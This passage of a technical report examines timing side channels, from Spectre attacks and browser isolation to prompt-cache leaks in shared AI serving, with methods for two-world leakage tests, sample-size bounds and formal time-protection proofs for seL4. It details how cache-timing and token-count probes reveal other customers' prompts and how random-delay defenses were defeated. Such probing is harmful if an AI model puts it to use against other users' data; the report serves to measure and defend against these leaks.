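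| Separate predictions for the kernel | Attackers can't train the predictor from inside the kernel | Wiebing and Giuffrida: 1.7 to 17 kB/s on recent Intel processors | New microcode, a new instruction and rearranged kernel code |
| Privilege labels on predictions | The processor always applies the right label | Fletch: 5.6 KiB/s | Microcode, up to 2.7% |
| Barrier on switches | Linux uses it at every boundary that matters | Semiconductor Engineering: 32 bytes/s on AMD Zen 4 | An additional barrier, about 1% |
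| Cleaning before use | Nothing retrains the predictor in between | The Hacker News: 5.47 bytes/s on AMD Zen 2, with 92% accuracy | AMD plans a kernel patch |

Even the slowest of these attacks can do damage. At 5.47 bytes per second, reading a 16-byte encryption key takes about three seconds once the attacker knows where it is. The MIT researchers found and read the file of password hashes in five of ten attempts.

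On September 29, Kovacs (2026) reported another attack, Branch Target Reuse, in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*. It targets software that generates machine code while running. The processor can keep predictions for old code after new code replaces it in memory, and so jump into the middle of the new code. Accounts of the attack's speed differ by a factor of about 700. TechRadar's *Notorious Spectre CPU vulnerability returns hitting JIT engines via side channel attacks* gives an expected 5.4 to 5.7 kB per second, while Linuxiac's *New Spectre-v2 BTR Attack Can Leak Linux Kernel Memory* gives about 8 bytes per second for the demonstration. Linux now deletes stored predictions when it reuses memory for its filters.

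### Coarser clocks and separate processes

Kocher and colleagues showed that Spectre also works from a web page, using a script that read the memory of the browser process running it. The script has to distinguish a cached read from an uncached one, which takes roughly 100 nanoseconds longer. In early 2018, browser makers therefore gave web pages less precise clocks. They also disabled a form of shared memory that let a page build its own clock by having one thread count while another measured.

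A coarse clock slows the attack. If the clock advances only every 100 microseconds, the attacker can repeat the read 1,000 times between two clock readings, resetting the cache each time, so that the small timing differences add up to a whole tick. Adding random noise to the clock forces the attacker to take more measurements, but averaging them still recovers the signal.

Browser makers then turned to process isolation. Chrome began running different websites in separate operating-system processes, so a page that reads all the memory in its own process finds little data from other sites. This uses more memory because each process needs its own copy of some data.

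*Spectre is here to stay* (2019), by McIlroy and colleagues at Google, argues that software inside the browser can't fully prevent Spectre attacks on current hardware. Browsers had relied on the rules of the programming language, such as bounds checks, to keep a page away from other data in the same process. A processor can break all of these rules during speculative execution, so McIlroy and colleagues concluded that untrusted code in any language can read all the memory in its own process. The software fixes they examined each blocked only particular kinds of misprediction and often slowed programs considerably, and they knew of no combination that blocked every kind. Making clocks coarser doesn't close the channel either, so they argued that secrets should be kept in a different process from untrusted code.

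McIlroy and colleagues' conclusion is about untrusted code that shares a process with secrets. A program whose author wants to protect it is an easier case. *SoK* (2021), a survey of software defenses, treats cryptographic code separately from the isolation of untrusted code. Researchers have since designed and verified a way to protect cryptographic programs against all known classes of Spectre attacks. This narrows that conclusion but doesn't contradict it, because a browser can't rely on a malicious page to protect the browser's secrets.

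Recent defenses also rely more on the hardware. One software method, speculative load hardening, tracks whether the processor has mispredicted a branch and hides data if it has. *Triosecuris* (2026) explains that an attacker who controls the indirect-branch predictor can make the processor jump past the tracking instructions. *dfence* (2026) proposes speculation barriers that combine hardware and software. But *CCX* (2026), which describes a system for running protected programs on Arm processors, says absolute claims are nearly impossible because most modern hardware countermeasures have proved insufficient over time.

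Cloudflare's Workers service runs many customers' programs in one process. To avoid the overhead of full isolation, Cloudflare used Dynamic Process Isolation, which watches for attacks and moves suspicious programs into their own processes. In 2026, researchers found the production version "insufficient", according to The Hacker News. Cloudflare improved the scheme and added protection keys, a processor feature that restricts access to memory within a process. The company found no sign that anyone had exploited the weakness in the previous three years.

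Process isolation has also failed. Branch Privilege Injection and VMScape both crossed boundaries between programs, but developers could identify the failed boundary and repair it without predicting what the next attack would look like. A detector, by contrast, has to recognize an attack in time, and attackers can change their behavior to avoid being noticed. TechRadar reports that Mozilla chose to concentrate on site isolation after the disclosure of Branch Target Reuse.

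### Applying this record to AI serving

Retpoline blocked one way of causing a harmful misprediction and left others open. Delaying the response to a cache hit has a similar weakness, because the time saved still shortens the wait for requests in the queue. A cache salt is more like the Meltdown patch, because it prevents the hit. A certifier can give such a fix more credit than one that only removes the signal used in a published attack.

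Cloudflare's experience is also relevant to defenses, such as Mirage, that activate only after detecting signs of probing. A certifier would have to show that every damaging attack triggers them early enough, but a single probe for a known document may not trigger Mirage at all.

Protections are sometimes left off because they slow the system down. Wiebing and Giuffrida report that Linux doesn't use the prediction barrier at every switch between a program and the kernel by default, because it would be too slow. Intel's control for disabling indirect prediction is also off by default. Providers of AI models have the same reason to leave off batch-invariant kernels or a scheduler that deliberately waits. The reviewers of WhatsApp's private AI service found Spectre protection turned off, although that doesn't show that performance was the reason. A certifier therefore has to check the settings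 on the production machines, including any that operators can change under heavy load.

A fix can also depend on hardware behavior that its designers don't know about. Sun and Xiao's small timing experiment failed in this way when GPU steps ran faster after an idle period. A certifier can't assume that a fix will work on other hardware either. According to SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips*, researchers read kernel memory at 338 bytes per second on a RISC-V processor, and software defenses for other processors don't transfer directly.

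AI serving differs from processors in ways that make a lasting repair more likely. A provider can turn off cache sharing between customers and measure the effect on performance, whereas turning off all speculative execution would make a processor wait at every unresolved branch. The provider can also read and change its scheduler's code, whereas Wiebing and Giuffrida had to work out the predictor's behavior through experiments. Tenants who only send prompts have fewer tools than a Spectre attacker, who runs programs on the victim's machine. Training Solo is a reason not to rely too much on this last difference, because its attacker used a service that the kernel offers to every program, and a tenant's prompts likewise determine some of the work that a serving engine does.

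Providers can deploy a software fix faster than chip makers can repair processors. Wiebing and Giuffrida reported their findings in March 2024, and the public disclosure came 14 months later, after chip makers and operating-system developers had worked on the problem. An AI company can update its own engine without waiting for its customers, but it may not do so. When McDonald and Bar Or reported a packet-size leak, some providers declined to fix it or never replied.

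Frequent updates also make earlier evidence less useful. A processor's predictor mostly stays the same between microcode updates, but a provider can replace its scheduler the day after a certifier tests it. Customers can't see when a provider changes a setting such as SGLang's scheduling order.

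## Testing for leaks and bounding what a test can miss

A certifier can test the two-world definition directly by running both worlds many times and trying to tell them apart. Any method that succeeds disproves the claim of security and puts a lower bound on how much the system leaks. If every method fails, that is weaker evidence for the claim, because the system may still leak in a way that nobody tried to detect.

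### How to run a two-world test

The steps below combine Sun and Xiao's method with the controls from *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a study of relays.

1. Fix the engine's version, settings and hardware, the observer's accounts and rate limits, and the traffic from other customers.
2. Toss a coin before each trial to choose the hit world or the miss world. Use new texts in every trial, so that nothing left in the cache affects the next one.
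3. Send the probe from one of the observer's accounts and ordinary requests from the others. Record everything that comes back, including token times, usage records, headers, bills and refusals.
4. Have the victim send its own text again, which should hit the cache, and have the observer send a fresh text, which should not.
5. Divide the trials into two parts. Use the first to train a distinguisher, a rule that guesses the world from the recordings, and score it on the second.
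6. Report the distinguisher's advantage with a confidence interval, along with both error rates.
7. Repeat the test on an idle engine and at several loads. Then freeze everything, including the distinguisher, and run it all again with new texts.

The controls in step 4 distinguish a secure system from a broken test. If the victim's own repeated request misses the cache, the cache never stored the text, so a miss by the observer doesn't show that the system is secure. Sun and colleagues call such a trial inconclusive.

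Without the split in step 5, a tester can find leaks that don't exist. Suppose someone tries 100 useless rules on 50 trials per world. By chance, each rule's measured advantage will typically be within 0.1 of zero, but the best of the 100 will reach about 0.25. On new trials, that rule's advantage will fall back to around zero. Sun and Xiao use all their data by cross-fitting, in which each part of the data is used for training in one round and for scoring in another.

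The tests under load used about 30 to 70 trials per world, enough to demonstrate a large leak. With four machines and a cache-aware router, for example, every 90% interval for the advantage had a lower bound of at least 0.47.

The test should use the same entry point as real customers. When Sun and Xiao put an encrypting proxy in front of the engine, their attack's false-positive rate rose from 0.13% to between 2.5% and 2.9%, for reasons they didn't isolate. A tester can evaluate fixes that only delay responses as they leave the system without new runs, by applying the delays to existing recordings of both worlds.

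### An audit of 17 providers

Customers can run a simpler version of this test from outside. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues report testing 17 providers this way in September and October 2024. Their null hypothesis was that what the victim sends does not affect how long the attacker waits for a first token.

In the main tests, the victim sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, each one token long. The attacker then sent a prompt that began with the same 4,750 letters and timed how long the first token of the response took to arrive. For comparison, the researchers timed entirely new prompts. They collected 250 timings of each kind, in random order.

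They compared the two sets with a one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For every possible cutoff, this test takes the share of potential hits that were faster than the cutoff and subtracts the share of misses that were. The largest difference, D, is also the advantage within the sample of an attacker who answers "cached" whenever the response beats the best cutoff. With *n* timings of each kind, the probability of a D this large when there is no caching is roughly

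p ≈ e^(−nD²).

Gu and colleagues reported caching only if p was below 10⁻⁸, and they used a lower threshold when they ran several tests on one service. For *n* = 250, the 10⁻⁸ threshold requires a D of at least √(18.4/250), or about 0.27, so they would usually not have reported a leak with an advantage of 0.2.

The audit had four levels. In the first, one user repeated an identical prompt. The other three used prompts with the same beginning, sent first by a single user, then by two users in one organization, and finally by users in different organizations. Gu and colleagues tested a service at the next level only if they had detected caching at the previous one. The largest tests used about 34 million input tokens and cost between $1.69 and $8.44 each on the chat models.

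The tests detected caching at eight providers. Seven of them shared a cache among all their customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the shared cache belonged to an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for uses such as search. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini shared entries only within an organization, as the companies' documentation stated.

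Gu and colleagues informed the providers in October 2024 and waited more than 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organizations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model.

Some of these leaks were easy to miss. Gu and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's embedding model shared a cache between organizations. They got p = 0.41 when the victim sent its prompt once, 0.20 when it sent the prompt five times, and 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ when it sent the prompt 25 times, so a tester who stopped at five requests would have missed the leak. The service probably spread requests over several machines, and a probe rarely reached one that held the text until the victim had sent it many times. At DeepSeek, response times didn't reveal the cache, even though usage records confirmed the hits.

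### Later tests

Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, used a similar test in November and December 2025, with 250 pairs of timings per comparison and the same threshold of 10⁻⁸. Fahey tested Groq, Fireworks and OpenAI, both directly and through OpenRouter, and concluded that none of them shared cache entries between accounts when customers used them directly. All three did share entries in OpenRouter's default mode, which sends customers' requests under OpenRouter's own credentials.

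Timing alone would have missed two of these three leaks. With Groq, p was 0.002, far above the threshold, although every token count returned showed a hit. With OpenAI, p was 0.61, and only 12 of the 250 probes (4.8%) reported cached tokens. Fahey's criterion for token counts required hits in more than half of the probes, but Fahey rightly counted the 12 as a leak because random prompts can't match by chance.

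Within a single Groq account, cache hits took 0.77 seconds on average, while misses took 0.46. A one-sided test that looks only for faster hits, like Gu and colleagues', might not have detected this. Fahey's direct test of Groq across accounts gave p = 0.008. This may be chance, since there were 18 comparisons and the usage records showed no sharing. The result also doesn't meet a threshold of 10⁻⁸, but that threshold is designed to avoid false accusations. A certifier would have to investigate the result, because for a certifier a missed leak is worse than a false alarm.

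Sun and colleagues relied mainly on token counts instead of timing. They surveyed 28 models that were popular on OpenRouter in the summer of 2026. Twelve leaked between accounts, and one did not leak on the route they tested. Eleven were inconclusive, and four were not tested. Without their controls, a tester could have counted some or all of the 11 inconclusive models as secure.

Sun and colleagues also tested three unnamed providers directly. At one, two teams that used the same conversation identifier saw 832 cached tokens beyond the usual 128. This suggests that the teams shared cache entries, but the researchers didn't vary the identifier to confirm its role. Neither study retested all 17 providers from 2024, so the earlier results are a poor guide to how most of them behave now.

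### Leakage tests from cryptography

Cryptographers have studied timing attacks since 1996 and have developed their own tests for them. One common approach, Test Vector Leakage Assessment (TVLA), often uses a fixed-versus-random test. A tester runs a program many times, mixing runs on one fixed input with runs on random inputs, and compares the two groups with Welch's t-test:

t = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂),

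where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of runs. By convention, t above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as a leak. This happens by chance about once in 150,000 tests.

For AI serving, the fixed input would be the secret text, and the random inputs would be its replacements in the miss world. But the t-test compares only averages. Suppose a response takes 200 ms when the text isn't cached, and either 100 or 300 ms, with equal probability, when it is. Both cases average 200 ms, so t would stay near zero no matter how many runs the tester made, even though an observer could tell the two cases apart every time.

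With enough runs, the test also detects differences too small to matter. If hits are 1 ms faster on average and times are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 50 ms, the one-shot advantage is only 0.008, but t still reaches 4.5 after about 100,000 runs of each kind.

*SILENT* (Dunsche, Erinola and colleagues, 2025) compares several such tools. One of them, dudect, applies a series of t-tests to different parts of the data and keeps measuring until it finds a leak, so a clean result depends partly on how long the tester waited. Its threshold is also very conservative, and in the paper's simulations it failed to detect leaks that the other tools found reliably. Another tool, tlsfuzzer, reports a leak if any of four tests finds one, which can raise the false-positive rate to four times the intended level.

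All the older tools assume that measurements are independent, but on a real machine each run changes caches and clock speeds for the next. When neighboring measurements resembled each other, the older tools reported false leaks too often. This probably explains a false alarm about the cryptographic library mbedTLS. A serving engine has the same problem because its load changes slowly. Choosing the world for each trial by coin toss prevents a busy hour from affecting only one world, but the analysis still has to allow for the effect of one trial on the next.

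ISO/IEC 17825, an international standard for testing cryptographic modules, adopted TVLA in its 2016 edition. In *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825* (2019), Whitnall and Oswald found serious flaws in how the standard applies TVLA and questioned whether leakage detection alone can establish that a device is secure.

Dunsche and colleagues' test, SILENT, allows for dependent measurements and compares whole distributions instead of averages. It reports a leak only if the two distributions differ by more than a threshold, Δ, that the tester sets. They tried it on KyberSlash, a leak of about 20 clock cycles in encryption software. The software passed with a threshold of 100 nanoseconds, which some researchers consider the smallest exploitable difference, but failed with a threshold near one clock cycle. A certificate based on such a test has to state the threshold and the reason for choosing it.

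SILENT also controls the rate of false alarms, which suits a developer who doesn't want to spend days chasing nonexistent bugs. A certifier needs to limit the chance of missing a leak, and so should start by assuming that the system leaks more than the claim allows and certify it only if the test provides enough evidence to reject that assumption.

### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a distinguisher answers "cached" at rate *p* in the hit world and *q* in the miss world, so that its advantage is *p* − *q*. The number of trials needed per world is about

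n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)².

The 1.645 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If both rates are near one half, the bracket is about 0.5. Detecting an advantage of 0.1 then takes 6.18 × 0.5 / 0.01, or about 310, trials per world. The table assumes that the tester runs trials one at a time, at ten seconds each.

| Advantage to detect | Trials per world | Time for both worlds |
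|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50 | 17 minutes |
| 0.1 | 310 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.01 | 31,000 | 7 days |
| 0.001 | 3.1 million | 2 years |

The same numbers apply to a certifier who wants to show that a distinguisher's advantage is small. If the true advantage is zero, 31,000 trials per world give an 80% chance that the upper 95% confidence limit is below 0.01. With 310 trials per world, the limit is 0.066 even if the measured advantage is zero. The certifier also has to repeat the test for each load and text length the claim covers, and the provider may update its engine before the tests are finished.

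Some leaks are rare but unmistakable, such as another customer's cached tokens in a usage record. If such an event has probability *r* per trial, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*, so 3,000 clean trials give 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean trials. If one event occurs, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, so Sun and Xiao's one false positive in 782 trials gives a bound of 0.61%.

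The 3/*n* rule doesn't work for very small samples. In one of Sun and colleagues' experiments, a gateway chose between two provider keys at random. Customers read each other's cache entries in all three trials where it chose the same key for both, and in none of the three where it chose different keys. This is good evidence that the key matters, but the 95% interval for the leak rate with different keys extends to 71%.

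Repeated probes can also increase what an attacker gains from a small leak. If each probe raises the attacker's advantage by at most ε, the simplest bound for *m* probes is *m*ε. For ε = 0.01, this bound reaches 1 at 100 probes and no longer rules anything out. If the probes are independent, a sharper bound is 1 − (1 − ε)^m, as in the earlier example of a hundred epochs.

How fast an actual attack improves depends on the kind of leak. The table compares two systems that both have an advantage of 0.01 per probe. The first reveals the answer with certainty in 1% of probes and otherwise reveals nothing. The second always gives a noisy signal that reads "cached" in 50.5% of probes if the text is cached and in 49.5% if it isn't.

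| Independent probes | Simple bound | Certain but rare leak | Constant faint signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.68 |

The attacker gets another independent probe only after a new cache epoch has begun and the victim has sent the text again in it. A certifier who knows only ε has to assume that the leak is the faster kind.

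### What a failed attack leaves open

Each of these limits applies only to one distinguisher, used on particular recordings made under particular conditions. The definition of security covers every distinguisher, so a failed attack may mean only that the tester chose a poor distinguisher. Sun and Xiao added KVGov's random delays to their recordings. They first grouped the responses by the gaps between their arrival times, and the advantage fell as low as 0.41. They then grouped the same responses using the regular interval between the engine's steps, and the advantage was at least 0.987 at up to half of capacity.

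Small errors in the setup can have the same effect. When two servers passed requests to one engine, the attacker's requests arrived out of order and the advantage dropped to 0.38. Sending the groups of requests 30 ms apart restored it to 0.93. On an H100 GPU, an attack designed for the L40S found no step boundaries, but versions adapted to the H100 worked almost perfectly on longer texts at low load.

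The server's load also affects how much leakage a test detects. In one test on SGLang, other customers' traffic nearly filled the memory, and the probe hit in only 3% to 17% of the trials where the victim had sent the text. A tester who tried only that load would have seen little leakage, even though the same attack had an advantage of at least 0.96 on an idle engine.

Whether a test finds a leak can depend on which outputs it measures. Token counts revealed caches at DeepSeek and Groq that timing tests missed, and the timing of requests queued behind a probe can reveal a cache hit when the probe's own timing shows almost no sign of it.

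A certifier can check how sensitive a test is by planting a leak of known size, for instance by switching off the cache salt in a small random share of trials. If the analysts can't find a planted leak with an advantage of 0.05, their clean result can't support a claim that any leak has an advantage of at most 0.01. If they do find it, that shows only that they can detect leaks of that kind.

A test cannot detect a leak it never triggers, however many trials it runs. NewAPI, an open-source gateway that Sun and colleagues examined, lets operators assign priorities to provider keys, and an operator might use these priorities to keep two groups of customers apart. But when a request fails, NewAPI retries it with a key of the next priority, which may belong to the other group. A test in which every request succeeds would miss this crossing, though the gateway's source code shows it can happen.

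## Proving that a timing channel is absent

A proof can cover runs that a tester never tries. Researchers write a mathematical model of the system and a statement about it, such as "no customer's output depends on another customer's text". They then construct the proof in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step. If the check succeeds, the statement is true for every input and every order of events in the model. The statement is true of the real system only as far as the model matches that system.

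### What the seL4 proofs cover

seL4 is a small operating-system kernel with well over a million lines of machine-checked proof. At the top of this proof is a statement of confidentiality. Below it come a specification of what each system call does, the C code and finally the binary. For each level, a proof shows that it does only what the level above allows. This relation is called refinement.

Refinement preserves ordinary correctness but not secrecy. Suppose a specification allows a function to return any integer, because its author had a random-number generator in mind. A programmer can satisfy this specification by returning a secret key. The seL4 specification avoids this problem by leaving no observable choice to the implementation.

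Like the definitions of noninterference described earlier, the confidentiality theorem compares two runs that differ only in a secret. According to slides from the research organization NICTA (2013), it covers all 8,830 lines of the kernel's C code. It assumes that devices can't write to memory directly or deliver interrupts, and that nobody changes which programs may communicate.

The theorem doesn't cover timing channels. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* explains that the conclusion holds only for channels visible in the model of the hardware, and that information-flow proofs "can never be absolute". The model includes the value at each memory location but not whether a copy of it is in a cache, so two runs that differ only in the state of the cache look the same. A comparable proof for a serving engine would rule out a leak through the count of cached tokens but not one through the time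 to first token.

### Flush, partition and pad

*Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) presents an experimental version of seL4 with mechanisms meant to close timing channels between programs. The kernel either divides each shared hardware resource among the security domains or resets it whenever the processor switches domains.

It divides the larger caches by page coloring. Each page of memory can occupy only certain places in such a cache, and pages that compete for the same places have the same color. A cache of size S, in which each address has w possible places, has

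S / (w × P)

colors if pages have size P. The second-level cache of the Intel processor that Ge and colleagues tested holds 256 KiB and has w = 8, so with 4 KiB pages it has eight colors. The kernel can give four to each of two domains, whose data then never compete. The first-level data cache holds 32 KiB and also has w = 8. It has only one color, so the kernel has to flush it at every switch, along with the branch predictor and other state inside the core.

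Partitioning the programs isn't enough if they share a kernel. In one test, a sender made one of three system calls or did nothing, while a receiver counted cache misses in the parts of the cache that the kernel's code used. The channel carried 0.79 bits every 2 ms, or 395 bits per second, even though the programs had no colors in common. Ge and colleagues therefore give each domain its own copy of the kernel, stored in memory of that domain's colors.

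Flushing a cache takes longer when it holds more modified data, so the duration of the flush can carry a signal. An interrupt can also carry a signal if one domain schedules it to arrive during another's turn. The kernel handles these channels in sequence when it switches domains.

1. It blocks the old domain's interrupts and changes to the new domain's copy of the kernel.
2. It allows the new domain's interrupts.
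3. It flushes the state inside the core.
4. It loads the little data that the kernel copies still share, always in the same order.
5. It waits until a fixed time after the timer interrupt that started the switch, then lets the new domain run.

The table gives the leakage that Ge and colleagues measured, in thousandths of a bit per use. The last column gives the highest estimate that noise alone would plausibly produce, which they found by shuffling the data to remove any real signal.

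| Channel | Unprotected | Protected | Noise limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, first-level data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Intel, second-level cache | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |
| Intel, duration of the flush | 8.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Arm, first-level data cache | 2,000 | 30.2 | 39.7 |
| Arm, second-level cache | 1,900 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Arm, duration of the flush | 1,400 | 210 | 237 |

The second-level cache on the Intel processor still leaked information. Ge and colleagues attribute this to the prefetcher, a circuit that loads data before a program requests it, which their kernel could not reset. Turning the prefetcher off reduced the leak from 50.5 to 6.4 thousandths of a bit per use, still above the noise limit of 4.1. If two domains alternate in turns of 10 ms, a sender can use the channel 50 times per second. With the prefetcher on, that leaks 2.5 bits per second, enough to send a 128-bit key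 in about 51 seconds.

The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the noise limit is nearly a quarter of a bit. The protected value is below that limit, but the test could have missed a leak of a fifth of a bit per use.

Overhead was low. A switch on the Intel processor took about 30 microseconds instead of less than one, but switches happen only every 10 milliseconds or so. For each processor, Ge and colleagues chose two benchmark programs, the one slowed most by a smaller cache and the one slowed least. With half the cache and full padding, one ran 0.1% slower on Intel and the other 5.5% slower. On Arm, one ran 0.3% slower and the other 2% faster, because its neighbor could no longer push its data out of the cache. Sending a message between programs took 13% to 15% longer on Arm and about as long as before on Intel.

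These results don't cover the memory bus or other links with limited bandwidth. To stop a cooperating sender, Ge and colleagues assume that only one domain runs at a time, even on a processor with several cores. The results don't cover the channel described earlier, which runs between GPUs through a server's main memory.

### How to prove it without predicting time

Nobody can predict exactly how long each instruction takes on a modern processor, since the details are unpublished and far too complex for a proof. Heiser, Klein and Murray (2019), in *Can We Prove Time Protection?*, argue that this doesn't matter. They treat the duration of an instruction as an unknown function of the hardware's state,

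duration = f(state).

If the state that determines the duration of an observer's instruction is the same in two runs, the duration is the same too, regardless of how it depends on that state. This turns a question about timing into a question about what is stored where, which the existing seL4 proofs can handle. The argument assumes that the hardware offers ways to partition or reset its state, that those ways work, and that no other state affects timing.

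*Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) turned this argument into a formal model. The model divides the hidden state of the hardware into a part that the kernel can flush, a part that it can partition, and a clock. Programs and the kernel change this state through reads and writes. The kernel can also flush the core, flush chosen addresses from the outer caches, or wait until a set time. The model does not specify how a read changes a cache.

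It also does not specify the order of memory accesses, because processors rearrange them. Buckley and colleagues record every address that an operation might touch. They deliberately overestimate this set, so if the kernel looks up one entry in a table, for example, the set may include the whole table. The proof then covers every possible sequence of accesses within the set, provided that the sequence the processor follows depends only on state visible to the running domain.

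Suppose domain B holds a secret and domain A runs next. Compare two runs that differ only in that secret.

1. During its turn, B may change the flushable state in any way, and also its own partition and the clock. It can't change A's partition, because every address it might touch lies in its own.
2. The kernel flushes the core, which removes B's traces from the flushable state.
3. The kernel waits until the fixed time, so the clock reads the same in both runs.
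4. A starts with the same flushable state, partition and clock reading in both runs, so its own timing can't differ.

Buckley and colleagues proved in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL that no secret reaches the timing state another domain can observe if the kernel meets three conditions. It must not leak secrets through storage, where the set of touched addresses counts as observable. Each operation must stay within the running domain's partition, and the kernel must switch domains correctly. The team hadn't finished proving that seL4 meets these conditions. Recording touched addresses turned many read-only operations into ones that change the model's state, and hundreds of existing lemmas relied on the state staying the same. The team had made little progress on repairing the refinement proofs, which would extend the result to the C code and the binary.

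The theorem also covers only a single core without hyperthreading, where domains that can't communicate take turns in fixed time slices. The slices must be fixed because if domain B could end its turn early, the time at which domain A started would reveal how busy B had been. The scheduler therefore can't be work-conserving across domains.

Allowing messages would add a further difficulty. Suppose A may send notifications to B but must learn nothing about B. The kernel delivers a notification by writing to B's memory, and the time this takes depends on what B has left in the cache. A can therefore learn about B by timing the delivery.

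Formal work also exposed a weakness in the earlier design. Ge and colleagues had loaded the remaining shared kernel data at each switch to bring the cache into a known state. Buckley and colleagues realized that no sequence of ordinary reads can guarantee this unless the cache's eviction policy is known, and makers of modern processors generally don't publish it. They now think a redesigned kernel can avoid the problem because it needs to share almost nothing.

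*Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection* (Liang, 2025) demonstrated a proof method on a small part of the seL4 kernel and argued that it would scale to the rest. In *Where are we with time protection?*, a talk at the seL4 Summit in September 2026, Sison described the verification as ongoing. Sison reported that a new approach had removed the main cause of the broken proofs and that the team had built ways for protected domains to communicate.

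### Hardware that can forget

Researchers have made more progress on the hardware, using RISC-V, an open instruction set whose processors anyone can modify. An instruction called fence.t resets all hidden state inside the core and takes at least a specified time. Buckley and colleagues, who used fence.t in their own tests, report that it added 0.4% to the chip area of a simple RISC-V core.

Faster processors are harder to reset because some hidden state is also essential to the running program. For instance, they constantly move a program's values between physical registers and keep a table of where each value is. Clearing this table closes a possible channel but loses the program's data. *fence.t.s* (Wistoff, Heiser and Benini, 2024) solved this by saving the registers to memory, clearing everything, restoring the registers and padding the whole procedure to 15,000 cycles.

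Researchers added one instruction to the OpenC910, a commercial high-performance processor design, and ran it on a programmable chip. Leakage through the three components they report fell below the noise limit. Programs ran 1% slower on average, with a switch every 10 million cycles. This tested only one core design and is not a proof, but it suggests that a complex processor can support the reset that the seL4 proof assumes.

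### Contracts for what hardware may reveal

Only someone who knows the processor's design can establish the third assumption, that no other state affects timing. A hardware-software contract makes this knowledge usable in a proof by listing what each instruction may reveal through side channels, so programmers don't need to know how the processor works inside.

Reineke (2026), in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts*, gives the example of a simple processor on which a division takes one cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1, and 32 cycles otherwise. A contract for it could specify that every division reveals its divisor. Running a program under the contract yields a trace, the list of everything the program may reveal. The processor satisfies the contract if, for any two runs that begin with the same hidden hardware state,

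equal contract traces ⇒ equal observations by the attacker.

A contract that listed only the number being divided would fail this test, because dividing 0 by 0 and dividing 0 by 42 would give equal traces even though one takes a single cycle and the other takes 32.

The programmer must then write a program whose trace doesn't depend on secrets. On this processor, the program can safely divide a secret by 7, but not 7 by a secret. If the program meets this condition and the processor satisfies the contract, running it there leaks no secret to the attacker that the contract covers.

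*Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors* (2025) describes a tool that derived leakage contracts for six processor cores from their designs. In *Granite*, Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala (2026) went further with a machine-checked proof that the cycle-by-cycle timing of a small RISC-V processor depends only on what its contract lists. The processor runs ahead of unresolved branches and handles interrupts. They combined this proof with an analysis of an encryption program, so the final theorem covers the program and the processor together and does not rely on the contract being right.

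Lau and colleagues' first contract wrongly omitted writes to the register that tells the processor where to jump when an interrupt arrives. A secret in that register would change which instructions run next, and therefore the timing. Earlier researchers who verified software for RISC-V had missed this because a proof about software alone can be completed without considering it. Lau and colleagues could not complete their proof until they added the missing clause. They still have to assume that their model of the memory system is correct, and their proof covers only one hardware thread. They also note that abstract processor models, such as that of Guarnieri and colleagues, leave out cycle-level details through which a real design can leak.

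Proofs like these don't yet cover the processors in data centers. Reineke writes that current methods work only for relatively simple designs, and that outside researchers can't analyze commercial designs because they are secret. Arm and Intel offer a mode in which certain instructions take the same time whatever data they process. But their instruction sets don't rule out timing differences caused by speculative execution, and nobody has worked out how to express these guarantees precisely as a contract.

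Researchers can still test a closed processor against a contract. The tool Revizor generates random programs and runs each with many inputs, both on the processor and in an emulator that records what the contract allows the program to reveal. If two inputs give the same record but leave different traces in the processor's cache, the processor has violated the contract. *Revizor* (2021) reports that the tool's first version found known leaks, such as Spectre, and new variants in Intel processors.

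*Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues, 2025) extended the tool to the boundaries between virtual machines, and between programs and the kernel. In 88 machine-days on six Intel and AMD processors, the tool found four new leaks and raised only two false alarms. One leak exposed cached memory from one virtual machine to another. A run that finds no leaks doesn't prove compliance, for the same reasons that a failed attack on a serving engine doesn't.

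### What carries over to a serving engine

The central idea carries over to AI serving. A certifier need not predict how long a GPU takes if a proof can show that everything a tenant's timing depends on is the same in both worlds. The overhead would be higher, though. Flushing a first-level cache slows a processor only slightly, because a program that has waited several milliseconds for its turn would find little of its own data there anyway. But a serving engine gains most of its capacity by processing different tenants' requests in the same step, which it couldn't do if tenants had to take turns.

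Suppose 48 tenants are each decoding one request. If they took turns, as domains do in seL4, the GPU would fetch the model's weights 48 times instead of once, and the provider would lose most of its decode capacity. Heiser and colleagues call hyperthreading fundamentally insecure because it raises utilization by letting two programs use one core at once. Batching relies on the same kind of sharing, so strict time protection suits only tenants large enough to fill their own batches.

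A provider can keep the shared batch if it controls when results leave the system, as in the design with a scheduler replica. The proof must then establish an upper limit on the duration of every step, because a late result would reveal information, but it no longer has to show that the GPU's internal state is free of secrets. Klein, Andronick and colleagues list a worst-case timing analysis of the kernel's binary among seL4's verification results. A provider would need a similar analysis for each type of GPU step, and a table of measured durations can't replace it.

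Either route requires parts that a certifier can't take for granted.

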